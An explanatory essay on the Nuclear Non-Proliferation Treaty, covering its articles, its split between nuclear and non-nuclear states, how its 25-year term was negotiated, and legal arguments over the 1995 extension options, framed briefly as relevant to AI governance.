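# The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-Year Term, Its Indefinite Extension in 1995, and Two-Tier Agreements on AI

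## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asks of each group of states

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the treaty, five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals and promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members, called non-nuclear-weapon states, promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and open their nuclear industries to international inspectors. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970 for a first term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent on 11 May 1995. People who think about AI governance have begun to study the treaty because it leaves a dangerous technology with a few states and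 denies it to the rest. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, draws lessons for AI from it in the magazine Asterisk.

### The spread that governments feared

The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had tested nuclear weapons by the start of 1963. That March, President Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. He said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25. Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traced the forecast to a secret study that Defence Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. McNamara expected that eight more states (China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel) might have the weapon by 1973, and that many others could follow as the cost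 fell by a factor of two to five.

US intelligence analysts were calmer in private. The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a secret estimate from June of that year, listed eight countries besides France that could build a working nuclear force within a decade. Canada could test a device one to two years after deciding to, Israel and Sweden in two to three, West Germany and India in four to five, and Italy and Japan in five to six. Only the eighth, China, had started. The analysts thought political and military motives would matter more than wealth or technical skill. Canada supports their view, since it was the closest of the other seven to a bomb but McNamara had rated its desire for one "very low". Burr (2012), in *Declassified 1964 National Intelligence Estimate Predicts India's Bomb But Not Israel's*, published this estimate with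 its successor of October 1964. In both, the agencies expected no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years, though by the second they put the chance that India would decide to build a bomb at better than even.

The public forecast is the one people remember, but it is a poor measure of what the treaty later achieved, because some of the predicted weapons would not have been built even without the treaty. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts made since the beginning of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic.

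After China's first nuclear test, on 16 October 1964, a panel of advisers to President Johnson, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, reported that the world was "fast approaching a point of no return". The committee expected that if India or Japan built a bomb in response, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would follow, and considered it unrealistic to hope that Germany would then hold back. It urged the widest possible treaty, with strong pressure on key countries to join. It also acknowledged that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely while the two superpowers continued their arms race, a point non-nuclear governments would repeat for decades.

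Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, but for different reasons. According to CSSS and JMCNS's *NPT Briefing Book* (2019), a handbook for diplomats, the Americans feared that a nuclear-armed ally might drag them into a catastrophic war they could not control, while the Soviets saw after the Chinese test that they might soon have several nuclear-armed neighbours. American officials had counted on the Soviet interest for some time. *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27* (Conger, 1962) forwarded a letter in which William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, was highly confident that Moscow would honour a ban on transferring nuclear weapons because it did not want even its own allies to have them.

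A dispute over Germany held up the treaty. The United States was promoting a "multilateral force", a NATO fleet with crews of mixed nationality and American nuclear missiles, and the Soviet Union feared that the plan would help Germany get the bomb. *The Negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, which Goldschmidt published in 1980 while chairing the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how the foreign ministers Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko broke the deadlock in secret talks at the end of 1966. The United States gave up the fleet, and the Soviet Union accepted that American nuclear weapons would stay on the soil of NATO allies and that the allies could consult about their use.

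The formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in a committee that, according to a declassified State Department paper, consisted of five NATO members, five Warsaw Pact members and eight non-aligned countries, including India and Brazil. France held one of the NATO seats but left it empty. The two superpowers had already settled the core of the text between themselves, and they spent another fifteen months getting the rest of the committee to accept it.

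### The duties, article by article

The treaty has eleven short articles, and the first six contain the bargain between states with nuclear weapons and those without (UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

Under Article I a nuclear-weapon state promises not to hand nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever", and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. It may therefore help another nuclear-weapon state design a bomb, but not give it one. The drafters chose this wording so that American help to the British programme could continue. Goldschmidt thought the article required no sacrifice from the five nuclear-weapon states, since they had never wanted to share the weapon.

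Under Article II, each non-nuclear-weapon state promises not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. The promise also covers "other nuclear explosive devices," which matters for Article V.

Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept "safeguards", a system of accounting and on-site inspection, on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, runs this system. The agency began work in Vienna in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy peacefully. From the start, its tasks were to promote nuclear power and to check that nobody diverted it to military ends. Article III also bars every party to the treaty, with or without nuclear weapons, from exporting nuclear material or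 specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply to the material.

Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors, and Goldschmidt reports that non-nuclear governments found this one of the hardest clauses to accept. Japan and West Germany worried that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to competitors. In response, Johnson and the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, offered in 1967 to open their own countries' civil plants to inspection, but the Soviet Union refused to do the same. Goldschmidt compared the offer to letting a traveller choose which of his suitcases customs inspects. By 1985 four of the five had voluntary agreements covering some of their civil plants.

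In return, the non-nuclear states asked for freedom to pursue any nuclear activity short of an explosion, which Article IV grants. All members have an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to help others develop it must do so, with due consideration for poorer regions. West Germany, Japan and Italy treated this as the condition for agreeing to the treaty. They read it as allowing a country to enrich uranium and separate plutonium, the two ways to make the material for a bomb, as long as inspectors monitored the work. West Germany signed an agreement with Britain and the Netherlands to enrich uranium on the day the treaty entered into force.

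Article V promises non-nuclear members the benefits of "peaceful nuclear explosions" at low cost, as compensation for a ban on carrying them out themselves. In the 1960s the superpowers were promoting such explosions for civil purposes, and India and Brazil fought hard to keep the right to conduct them. The Americans and Soviets replied that no technical test could distinguish a peaceful device from a weapon, so the ban had to cover both. Committees studied the idea from 1970 to 1975, but the United States stopped its civil tests in 1973, and no country ever received anything under the article. Goldschmidt called the clause a dead letter in 1980.

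Article VI, on disarmament, commits each member to negotiate "in good faith" towards three goals: stopping the nuclear arms race "at an early date", nuclear disarmament, and a treaty for the disarmament of all armed forces. All members have this duty, though only five have nuclear weapons to negotiate away. The phrase "at an early date" applies only to ending the arms race, and the article sets no date for disarmament. Non-nuclear governments had wanted far more. Sweden asked for a complete halt to nuclear testing, and many developing countries asked for specific disarmament steps and a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them. The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) describes the article as negotiated and then imposed by the two superpowers. Goldschmidt went further, arguing that the nuclear powers had removed all its binding force, but many lawyers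 and governments reject this reading.

### Deadlines, inspectors and penalties

The unevenness is plainest when one asks of each duty when it falls due and who checks it.

| Duty | Who owes it | Deadline in the text | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer (I) | Nuclear-weapon states | Applies at once | None |
| No acquisition (II) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Applies at once | IAEA safeguards |
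| Accept safeguards (III) | Non-nuclear-weapon states | Talks with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, or by the date of joining for later members; agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | IAEA |
| Export only under safeguards (III) | All members | Applies at once | IAEA, in the receiving country |
| Share peaceful technology (IV) | All members able to help | None | None |
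| Share benefits of peaceful explosions (V) | All members, in practice the nuclear-weapon states | Talks "as soon as possible" | None |
| Negotiate on disarmament (VI) | All members | "At an early date" for the arms race, none for disarmament | None |

Enforcement also differs between the two groups. The IAEA's Board of Governors can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, and the UN Security Council can then impose sanctions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research group, lists six states that the board has found in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. All six had joined as non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI notes that there is no verification of the disarmament commitments. The treaty also names no body to which a member could take a complaint about them. A complaint to the Security Council would be unlikely to succeed, because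 its five permanent members, each with a veto, have been the five nuclear-weapon states since Beijing took over China's seat in 1971.

Article X lets any member, including those with the stricter obligations, leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Each member makes that judgement for itself.

### The line at 1 January 1967

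Article IX divides states into two groups by defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That date had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, so no other state could qualify. France and China met the definition even though they did not join the treaty until 1992.

The line between the two groups is also nearly impossible to move. Any amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so each of the five can veto the admission of a sixth. India, which has not joined, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but the treaty still classes it as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining in 1991.

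Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's atomic programme, had already distinguished "horizontal" proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries, from "vertical" proliferation, the growth of existing arsenals. The draft treaty banned horizontal proliferation and left vertical proliferation to future talks. India and Brazil called this discriminatory. As compensation, they asked the nuclear powers to stop making new weapons and to convert part of their stockpiles to peaceful use in developing countries. Goldschmidt judged that the superpowers were never likely to agree. France, which qualified as a nuclear-weapon state, made a similar criticism. It dismissed the text as an agreement on "the non-armament of unarmed countries", but promised to behave exactly as if it had signed.

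The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to the reprint *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). The IAEA's list of the votes shows Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voting against, and India, Brazil, Argentina and France among those abstaining. Two months later the non-nuclear states held their own conference in Geneva. The three sponsoring governments had managed to delay it for a year, until it was too late to change the text, and Goldschmidt remembered the mood as bitter and resentful.

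In *The NPT and Options for Its Extension in 1995*, George Bunn (1994), who had worked on the treaty as an American official, gave the best reply to the charge of discrimination. He argued that a country benefits from giving up the bomb because its neighbours and rivals give it up too. That is a good answer for a state whose rivals are also on the lower tier, but it was a weak one for India, because China was on the upper tier and would stay there. In June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain pledged in the Security Council to help any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, but India did not think this security assurance was enough. Argentina and Brazil eventually joined the treaty in the 1990s, but India never has.

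### Members and their meetings

The treaty needed ratification by its three sponsors and forty other states, which took until March 1970. West Germany, Italy and Japan, among the countries it was chiefly meant to restrain, ratified only in 1975 and 1976, after long parliamentary debates about whether inspections would handicap their industries. Membership rose from 46, the figure Robichaud gives for the early years, to 91 in 1975, 110 in 1980, 128 in 1985 and 138 in 1990. France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states in 1992, and the Acronym Institute counted 178 members by the 1995 conference. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*, last reviewed in 2024, lists 190 members, or 191 with North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined. The Council on Foreign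 Relations counts nine nuclear-armed states today: the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

Members meet about every five years at a Review Conference to examine how governments are carrying out the treaty. Article VIII required only the first conference, held in 1975, and provided for later ones if a majority of members requested them. By custom the conference tries to agree on a final document by consensus, so a single government can block the document. Non-nuclear states use the conference to press for disarmament. Much of that pressure comes through the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that stood outside the Cold War alliances. More than 65 of the treaty's members belonged to the movement at the beginning of 1994.

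The most recent Review Conference, in New York, ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third in a row without one. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes much of the failure to a dispute between the United States and Iran. The dispute began on the opening day, when the United States objected to the Non-Aligned Movement's nomination of Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. The American delegation insisted that the document say Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, which were under IAEA safeguards at the time.

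## Why the treaty was first given a 25-year term

At first, both superpowers proposed a treaty with no end date. The American draft of 17 August 1965 would have kept it in force "indefinitely". The Soviet draft of 24 September gave it "unlimited duration", the wording of the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both drafts already allowed a state to withdraw if its supreme interests were in jeopardy. On 24 August 1967 the two governments gave the Geneva committee identical drafts, which combined the Soviet phrase with an American requirement that a withdrawing state explain its reasons to the Security Council.

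Unlimited duration was normal at the time. Graham pointed out in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1989) that the treaty on a nuclear-free Latin America was permanent too, and that governments assumed the same of the Antarctic and outer space treaties, which had no duration clause. But on 18 January 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union presented a new text, under which a conference would meet 25 years after the treaty took effect and decide, by a majority of the members, whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. That text became Article X, paragraph 2.

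### The allies object

The pressure for a limit came mostly from industrial countries allied with the United States, and Italy pressed hardest. When Washington consulted its allies on the treaty, the Italians and the Japanese proposed that any state should be free to withdraw if there had been no progress towards nuclear disarmament within five years. According to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, its head, William Foster, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk told the Italian ambassador in February 1967 that Moscow would not negotiate on such a clause. Rusk remarked that Italy seemed to be rejecting the idea of non-proliferation. The Americans offered a conference after five years to review how the treaty was working, but this did not satisfy the Italians.

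In August the Italian ambassador, Egidio Ortona, told Rusk that a permanent commitment would imply a political disparity between the non-nuclear countries and the nuclear powers. Italy wanted a renewable term of 15 years. In September its president, Giuseppe Saragat, spoke of 20 years. On 24 October the Italian delegation in Geneva submitted a formal amendment under which the treaty would last "X years" and then renew itself for successive terms of the same length, except for governments that had given six months' notice of withdrawal. The Italians left the number blank so that other delegations could suggest one.

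Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the standard history by an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the negotiations, sets out Italy's case against an unlimited term. The Italians argued that future generations would live in a very different technical world, and that to "imprison them in an iron corset" that could not be adjusted would risk bursting the corset. Some countries might also face constitutional difficulties in signing a treaty without end. The Italians saw withdrawal on grounds of supreme interests as a dramatic move that could set off a series of withdrawals, whereas letting membership lapse at the end of a term would be foreseen and ordinary. They thought the prospect of states leaving in this ordinary way was the most effective means of pushing the nuclear powers towards disarmament.

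Switzerland, which was neutral and had no seat on the committee, made the same connection more bluntly in a note of November 1967. It wanted the treaty to run for a fixed period, after which a conference would decide whether to renew it. The nuclear-weapon states could use that period to take specific steps to limit their arms. If they took none, the other states could not "take the responsibility of tying their hands indefinitely". The Swiss also found it hardly conceivable that a government could make an unlimited promise about a science that was developing so fast.

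West Germany objected to unlimited duration as well, and officials in Washington discussed the issue with the German embassy that October. Shaker reports that Bonn preferred a term of five or ten years, but this is less certain because he relies on a French law-journal article. By March 1968, when the West German government circulated a memorandum on the draft treaty, its main request on timing was for automatic review conferences every five years.

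In the autumn of 1967, the American and Soviet delegates who jointly chaired the committee received proposals from a dozen governments. Brazil, Burma, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Romania, Sweden and Egypt asked for changes on disarmament, peaceful explosions, inspections or security assurances. Only Italy and Switzerland asked for a time limit, probably because a permanent promise required the industrial allies to give up more than most countries. Italy, Japan and West Germany had all been on American lists of states that could build a bomb.

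The allies disagreed, and Canada and Britain preferred an unlimited treaty. So did Egypt, a leading non-aligned state, whose delegate said that permanence would make the treaty an effective brake on the spread of nuclear weapons. Egypt could also expect to gain from a lasting ban if Israel joined, because Israel had been running a reactor outside international inspection since 1963. When the 25-year clause appeared, the Egyptian delegate said that he could accept it only if it could not be used to end the treaty after 25 years.

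### What a deadline would encourage

Canada argued that a fixed-term treaty would be liable to fall apart when its term ended, and would therefore be much less effective while it lasted. Foster explained to the US Senate in 1968 that "whenever there is a deadline there will be an incentive" for nations to consider going nuclear immediately after it.

American officials had already worked through this argument with the Italians. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Italian Proposal for Modification of Withdrawal Provision* (1967) records a meeting on 5 July between Robert Kranich, an agency official, and Rinaldo Petrignani of the Italian embassy. Italy was then asking that states be able to leave after the five-year review conference, and had offered three versions of the clause. Two required no reason for leaving, and the other let a state leave if it judged that the treaty's purposes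 or provisions were not being fulfilled.

Kranich's objection started from a gap in the treaty, which forbids making a bomb but not preparing to make one. A member may stockpile plutonium under inspection. If every member knows that the treaty may end on a certain date, a government that is unsure of its neighbour has a reason to have everything ready by then, and the neighbour prepares for the same reason. Both may prepare without wanting the bomb and without breaking the treaty.

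Petrignani replied that inspections would keep states honest. Kranich answered that inspectors check whether material has been diverted to weapons and cannot detect preparations that involve no diversion. He added that a ban on preparations would be impossible to negotiate or police. American officials called this the "eight months pregnant" argument. Petrignani said he had never quite understood the argument before, but now did.

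The agency's paper for the meeting also argued that if enough states left, the remaining governments would have to negotiate a new treaty, and the first had already taken years. New disputes would come up, and by the time those disputes were settled, more countries might have the bomb.

These arguments were strongest against the five-year exit Italy was then proposing. The CIA estimated that Italy or Japan would need five to six years to reach a first test. At that pace, a government that wanted to be ready when a five-year treaty expired would have had to begin almost as soon as it joined. Under a 25-year treaty, it could have waited until about 1990. A permanent treaty would not have removed the incentive to prepare, because any member could still leave by invoking its supreme interests. But a departing state would have had to give a public reason, and members would have had no common expiry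 date to prepare for.

Both sides therefore agreed that an easy exit would change how governments behaved. Foster expected it to make non-nuclear states prepare to acquire nuclear weapons, while the Italians expected it to make nuclear-weapon states disarm. Neither had evidence of which effect would be larger, because no comparable treaty had ever come up for renewal.

### How the number became 25

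A 25-year term came up in private before any government proposed it in Geneva. According to another volume of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's internal history, when Ortona asked for 15 years in August 1967, Rusk replied that the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25, basing this on talks in June with Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister. But in early October the Soviet ambassador in Washington told Foster that his government had not seriously considered the question. By the end of the month, members of the Soviet delegation in Geneva were saying that they personally saw some merit in a decision on extension after a suitably long period, and that anything under 25 years was not worth considering.

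The American delegation in Geneva had reached the same figure. On 21 October it suggested to Washington that a treaty with an exit after 25 years would contain the problem "for as long a period as we can reasonably foresee". Under one option it outlined, a conference would vote on whether members had the right to denounce the treaty. Under the other, each government would decide for itself after hearing the conference's debate. The delegation warned that the Germans and Italians would not regard the vote as a real right to leave, since a majority would almost certainly refuse if the treaty was working. It thought an individual choice would win support in Germany, Italy and possibly Japan.

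The United States had a further reason to accommodate its allies on the treaty's duration. It was still arguing with the Soviet Union over how the IAEA would inspect Italy, West Germany and their partners in Euratom, the European nuclear community, which had its own inspectors. The American mission to NATO warned that the United States might not protect the allies' interests on inspection as well as it had hoped, which made it important to satisfy them on duration. The delegation in Geneva expected the Soviet decision to depend partly on whether a time limit was needed to bring in West Germany, whose membership the Soviet co-chairman, Ambassador Roshchin, had called essential. On 2 December Foster proposed to Roshchin a conference after 25 years, with each member then free to leave.

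The Soviet delegates were wary. One of them, Roland Timerbaev, asked whether the treaty would continue or lapse if the conference could not decide whether to extend it. The Americans thought this unlikely and supposed that the conference would go on until it made a decision. Their delegation then asked Washington for permission to tell the Soviets that the treaty would remain in force in the meantime. The final text does not address this question, and governments later argued over the omission. Roshchin worried that once somebody mentioned 25 years, others would ask for less. Foster told him that the two powers could stand firm because they were providing for the treaty's extension after 25 years, not limiting it to that term.

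In January 1968 the Soviet Union sent back its own version, which became the treaty's text. According to a part of the agency's history released by the U.S. Department of State, the Soviets kept the conference but cut two sentences from the American draft that gave each member an explicit right to denounce the treaty afterward. Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, objected that a state wanting to leave after 25 years would now depend on the will of the majority or on the existing withdrawal clause, which governments might then invoke more loosely. Roshchin replied that one article should not mention withdrawal twice, and that after 25 years it would not matter how anyone described it.

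Fisher saw little chance of persuading Moscow to change its position within two days, and the committee was about to reconvene. On his advice, Washington agreed to present the Soviet clause while reserving the right to propose changes. The allies had asked for a point at which each government could reconsider its own commitment, but after the cut, the clause provided for all the members to reconsider the treaty together, and a government that wanted to leave could be outvoted.

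The co-chairmen said publicly that they had listened to those who objected to a treaty with no time limit, and that the treaty had to last long enough to be a stable foundation for nuclear disarmament. Shaker mentions another possible reason, suggested by the American lawyer Mason Willrich. The nuclear age was barely 25 years old in 1968, and the next 25 years seemed likely to bring at least as much change. This reasoning may have made the figure easier to defend, but it does not appear in the American accounts of the bargaining. In those accounts, the number looks like a compromise between allies who wanted 15 or 20 years and a Soviet government that wanted no limit and would not go below 25, and nobody seems to have calculated how long the treaty needed to last.

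### Objections to 25 years, and Italy's second proposal

Some governments still thought the term too long, and Spain asked for 20 years. The January draft provided for only one review conference, five years after the treaty took effect, so members would have had to wait another 20 years for the conference on duration. In between, they could have adapted the treaty only by amending it, and the nuclear-weapon states could have vetoed any amendment. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, Australia's prime minister did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years when he could not know how the situation in his region would develop.

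In May 1968 Brazil and India told the UN General Assembly that a 25-year term would endorse and legitimise the growth of existing arsenals. Tanzania regretted that developing countries would remain comparatively backward in technology for a quarter of a century. A slightly shorter term would not have answered these objections, because they were about the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. In December 1967 Henry Owen, who ran policy planning at the State Department, had warned Rusk that India would probably want a treaty of only five years. He did not expect the Soviets to agree, and suggested that Washington might as well accept gracefully that India would not join.

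On 20 February 1968 Italy tried again, accepting a term of 25 years but still asking for an individual right to leave. Under its plan, the treaty would renew automatically every 25 years for all governments that had not given notice six months before the term ended. Canada objected that the existing clause already covered withdrawal. The Italian plan would have let a state leave without attending a renewal conference or explaining its decision to the Security Council.

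The American delegate also criticised letting members leave after 25 years without giving a reason. Yet Foster had offered Moscow something very close less than three months earlier. The main difference was that the American version would have required a government to hear the other members' arguments at a conference first. Once the Soviets had struck out that right, and the superpowers had a joint text that most of NATO welcomed, the United States had little reason to reopen the question for Italy. When Italy asked for other changes to the January draft, West Germany was the only ally in NATO's council to show sympathy.

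Italy and the others got periodic reviews instead of a shorter term. In 1967 the Americans had promoted a Japanese proposal for regular review conferences as a substitute for a time limit. Moscow had resisted, arguing that regular reviews contradicted the idea of unlimited duration. Sweden then suggested that a majority of members could call a review every five years, and on 10 March 1968 Roshchin accepted. The American delegate could now tell the Italians that periodic reviews gave the treaty much of the flexibility they were asking for. However, a review conference could not release any state from its promises, and the duration clause went into the treaty exactly as it had been drafted in January.

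## What the extension clause allowed the parties to decide

Article X, paragraph 2, as the superpowers drafted it in January 1968, called for a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should "continue in force indefinitely" or be extended for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty". In the years before 1995, diplomats and lawyers argued a good deal about what those words allowed.

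The parties could not end the treaty on the spot. Shaker concluded that the conference was "apparently not juridically entitled" to do so. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference, likewise writes in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) that the members met to decide how long the treaty should last, not whether to extend it.

### Three choices

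Under indefinite extension, the treaty would have no end date and the parties would not vote on its duration again. South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser wrote in its *South African Legal Opinion on Article X.2 of the NPT* (1994) that such a treaty could end only if every member withdrew or all of them agreed to end it.

The conference could instead choose one more fixed period, of any length. Graham, then general counsel of the US arms control agency, wrote in 1989 that even a week would be technically acceptable, though contrary to the spirit of the clause. The treaty would expire when that period ended, because the clause does not provide for a later extension.

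The option of several fixed "periods" is the least clear, because the treaty does not explain how one period would lead to the next or whether anybody could stop the series. K. Narayana Rao, an analyst whom Shaker quotes, thought the word made sense only if the conference could fix different periods and tie them to specified situations. That would have let a majority write conditions into the extension, such as progress on disarmament. Graham argued that the conference could only choose among the durations in the clause, and that any new and substantive condition would be an amendment, which needed far more than a majority.

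### A majority of all members

An option needed a majority of all the treaty's members, not only of those who voted, so abstaining or staying away had the same effect as voting no. With 178 members in April 1995, that meant 90 votes however many delegations came.

Bunn calculated how absences would raise the share of delegations an option needed to win. He assumed 170 members, which made the target 86 votes, and supposed that 80 per cent of them would attend, more than had come to any earlier meeting. An option would then need the support of more than 60 per cent of the delegations in the room. He advised supporters of any option to have about 120 governments on their side before the conference opened. Attendance was a worry because barely half the members came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994, according to *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), a volume of recollections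 by diplomats who took part. If only half of the 178 members had gone to New York the following April, the 89 delegations could not have adopted anything, even unanimously, but 175 members went.

The clause also lacked a method for choosing among several options. If 80 members had voted for indefinite extension, 60 for a series of periods and 35 for one fixed period, no option would have passed, even though all 175 wanted the treaty to continue. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) recounts that delegates therefore discussed at length whether to drop the least popular option after the first ballot or the second. They assumed that many governments saw a series of 25-year periods as their fallback, and dropping it early would have prevented those governments from switching to it.

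### If the conference reached no decision

The clause has no provision for a conference that fails to decide. By the late 1980s some governments were speaking as if the treaty would then lapse. On 9 June 1988 the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN General Assembly that the treaty "expires in 1995" and proposed a replacement. His plan would have required the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their weapons by 2010 and all other states to promise not to acquire any. India was not a member and had no vote on extension. That October the delegate of Nigeria, which was a member, also spoke of the treaty expiring in 1995, and warned that some non-nuclear-weapon states might have no reason to support an extension unless they first received legally binding promises that nobody would use nuclear weapons against them.

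This reading has some merit. People normally extend something that would otherwise run out, and an "additional" fixed period suggests that the first one was fixed as well. It is also hard to see why the drafters asked a majority to approve the treaty's continuation if it would have continued anyway.

But no sentence in the treaty ends anyone's obligations after 25 years, and the timing of the conference counts against the Indian and Nigerian view. The conference was to meet 25 years after the treaty took effect, so the treaty had to outlive that anniversary for the members to have anything to extend. The anniversary fell on 5 March 1995. The conference opened 43 days later and made its decision on 11 May, and until then the delegations met as parties to a treaty in force. The claim that the treaty would expire automatically on the anniversary is therefore very hard to defend, though the treaty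 might still have lapsed if the conference had closed without a decision.

Graham denied that as well, arguing that if governments boycotted the conference, or met and could not agree, the treaty would continue indefinitely until a majority decided otherwise. He pointed out that no government in the negotiations had argued that the treaty would end after 25 years, and that the State Department had told the US Senate in 1968 that the conference would decide "how much longer the treaty should continue". He also relied on Egypt's condition that the clause must not serve to end the treaty. That condition is weaker evidence than he supposed, because a delegate who was certain of the clause's meaning would hardly have needed to attach it.

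Graham took his account of the negotiations from Shaker's book. His view was also close to the answer the Americans had wanted to give the Soviet delegate Timerbaev in 1967, so he did not invent it for the occasion. But the drafters had noticed the gap and left it open, so their silence is poor evidence that everyone agreed on the answer.

The text and the record best support the conclusion that the treaty would stay in force while the decision was pending. Graham went further and held that it would continue indefinitely, which would have given supporters of permanence, without a vote, nearly everything for which the clause required a majority. The difference could have mattered in practice. Bunn thought that, without an agreed outline of a nuclear test ban, there might be too few votes in 1995 to do anything except suspend the conference and meet again later. The treaty would then have remained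 in force with its duration undecided.

Writers have also disagreed about whether a majority could deliberately end the treaty. George Fischer, in a 1971 book on the treaty, read the drafting record as allowing a majority "to put an end to the Treaty after twenty-five years", although he conceded that the text was ambiguous. The evidence Graham reports from him is that Britain had wanted an unlimited treaty and Spain a 20-year term. This shows that governments disagreed about the treaty's length, but not that they had given a majority the power to end it, and the text contains no such power. Fischer's reading was still close to right in its effects. The conference could not end the treaty while it sat, but 90 members could have voted for a single one-year extension, after which the treaty would have ended. Graham accepted this, and thought it reconciled Fischer's sentence with his own view.

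### The danger of a short extension

Some non-aligned governments wanted to use a short extension to press the nuclear powers for a comprehensive test ban. They proposed that, if the nuclear powers had not concluded a ban by 1995, the members should extend the treaty for about two years and hold another conference in 1997 to decide what to do next.

Bunn warned that a two-year extension could destroy the treaty by accident. The clause provides for only one extension conference, 25 years after the treaty's entry into force, and he thought there was a strong case that a second would be illegal. If the members had voted in 1995 for only two years, the treaty could have ended in 1997 even if most of them by then wanted to keep it. Bunn also raised the objection that American officials had made in 1967 to Italy's proposed five-year exit, that a known end date encourages governments to prepare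 for it. With a two-year extension, they would have had less than half as long to prepare.

South Africa's Office of the Chief State Law Adviser agreed that no second extension conference was possible. It considered the argument that the clause would apply again at the end of each fixed period, giving members the same choices, but found this reading too broad. It added, though, that the members' political will would ultimately settle the matter. That is a fair point, since a 1997 vote that every member accepted would probably have stood, whatever lawyers thought of it. The risk was that a government wanting to be free of the treaty could have declared the vote void and cited respectable legal opinion.

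Not everybody shared these doubts. In February 1993, about 30 specialists met at Harvard to discuss how the United States should prepare for the conference. According to the summary by Chrzanowski (1993), *Preparation for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Extension Conference in 1995*, their list of possible extensions included a fixed term with an understanding that the members could later vote for another. Many developing countries believed that the treaty permitted this, but Chrzanowski expected lawyers to argue about it.

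### How "periods" became rolling extension

Bunn had been general counsel of the US arms control agency when the clause was written, yet he too had to search the record to find out what "periods" meant. He looked because he wanted to offer non-nuclear governments a way to apply pressure without putting the whole treaty at risk.

The plural "periods" seemed to Bunn to add nothing, because two consecutive periods of 25 years would have the same result as one of 50. Lawyers presume that drafters do not include words that have no effect, so Bunn and a colleague, Charles Van Doren, went back to the negotiations and traced the word to the self-renewing terms in Italy's 1967 amendment. On Bunn's account, the American and Soviet drafters kept the successive terms but refused to let individual members leave easily. Members instead gained a right of "group withdrawal", which let them end the treaty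 for everybody at the close of a period.

From this Bunn developed the idea that became known as rolling extension. The 1995 conference, the only one with power to extend the treaty, would choose an open-ended series of 25-year periods, each starting automatically when the previous one ended. It would also authorise a later conference to stop the series by majority vote. Bunn argued that this later meeting would not be a second extension conference, because the 1995 conference would already have made the decision to extend and the later one could only end the series.

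The South African Office of the Chief State Law Adviser reached a similar result by elimination. Four periods of five years would be the same as a single period of 20 years, and an endless number of periods would be the same as indefinite extension. If the clause offered three different choices, something had to happen between one period and the next. The office suggested that the Review Conference held near the end of each period could decide whether the next one would begin. Under a "negative" mechanism, the next period would begin unless a majority voted against it. Under a "positive" mechanism, it would begin only if a majority voted for it. The office considered both lawful and left the choice to the politicians.

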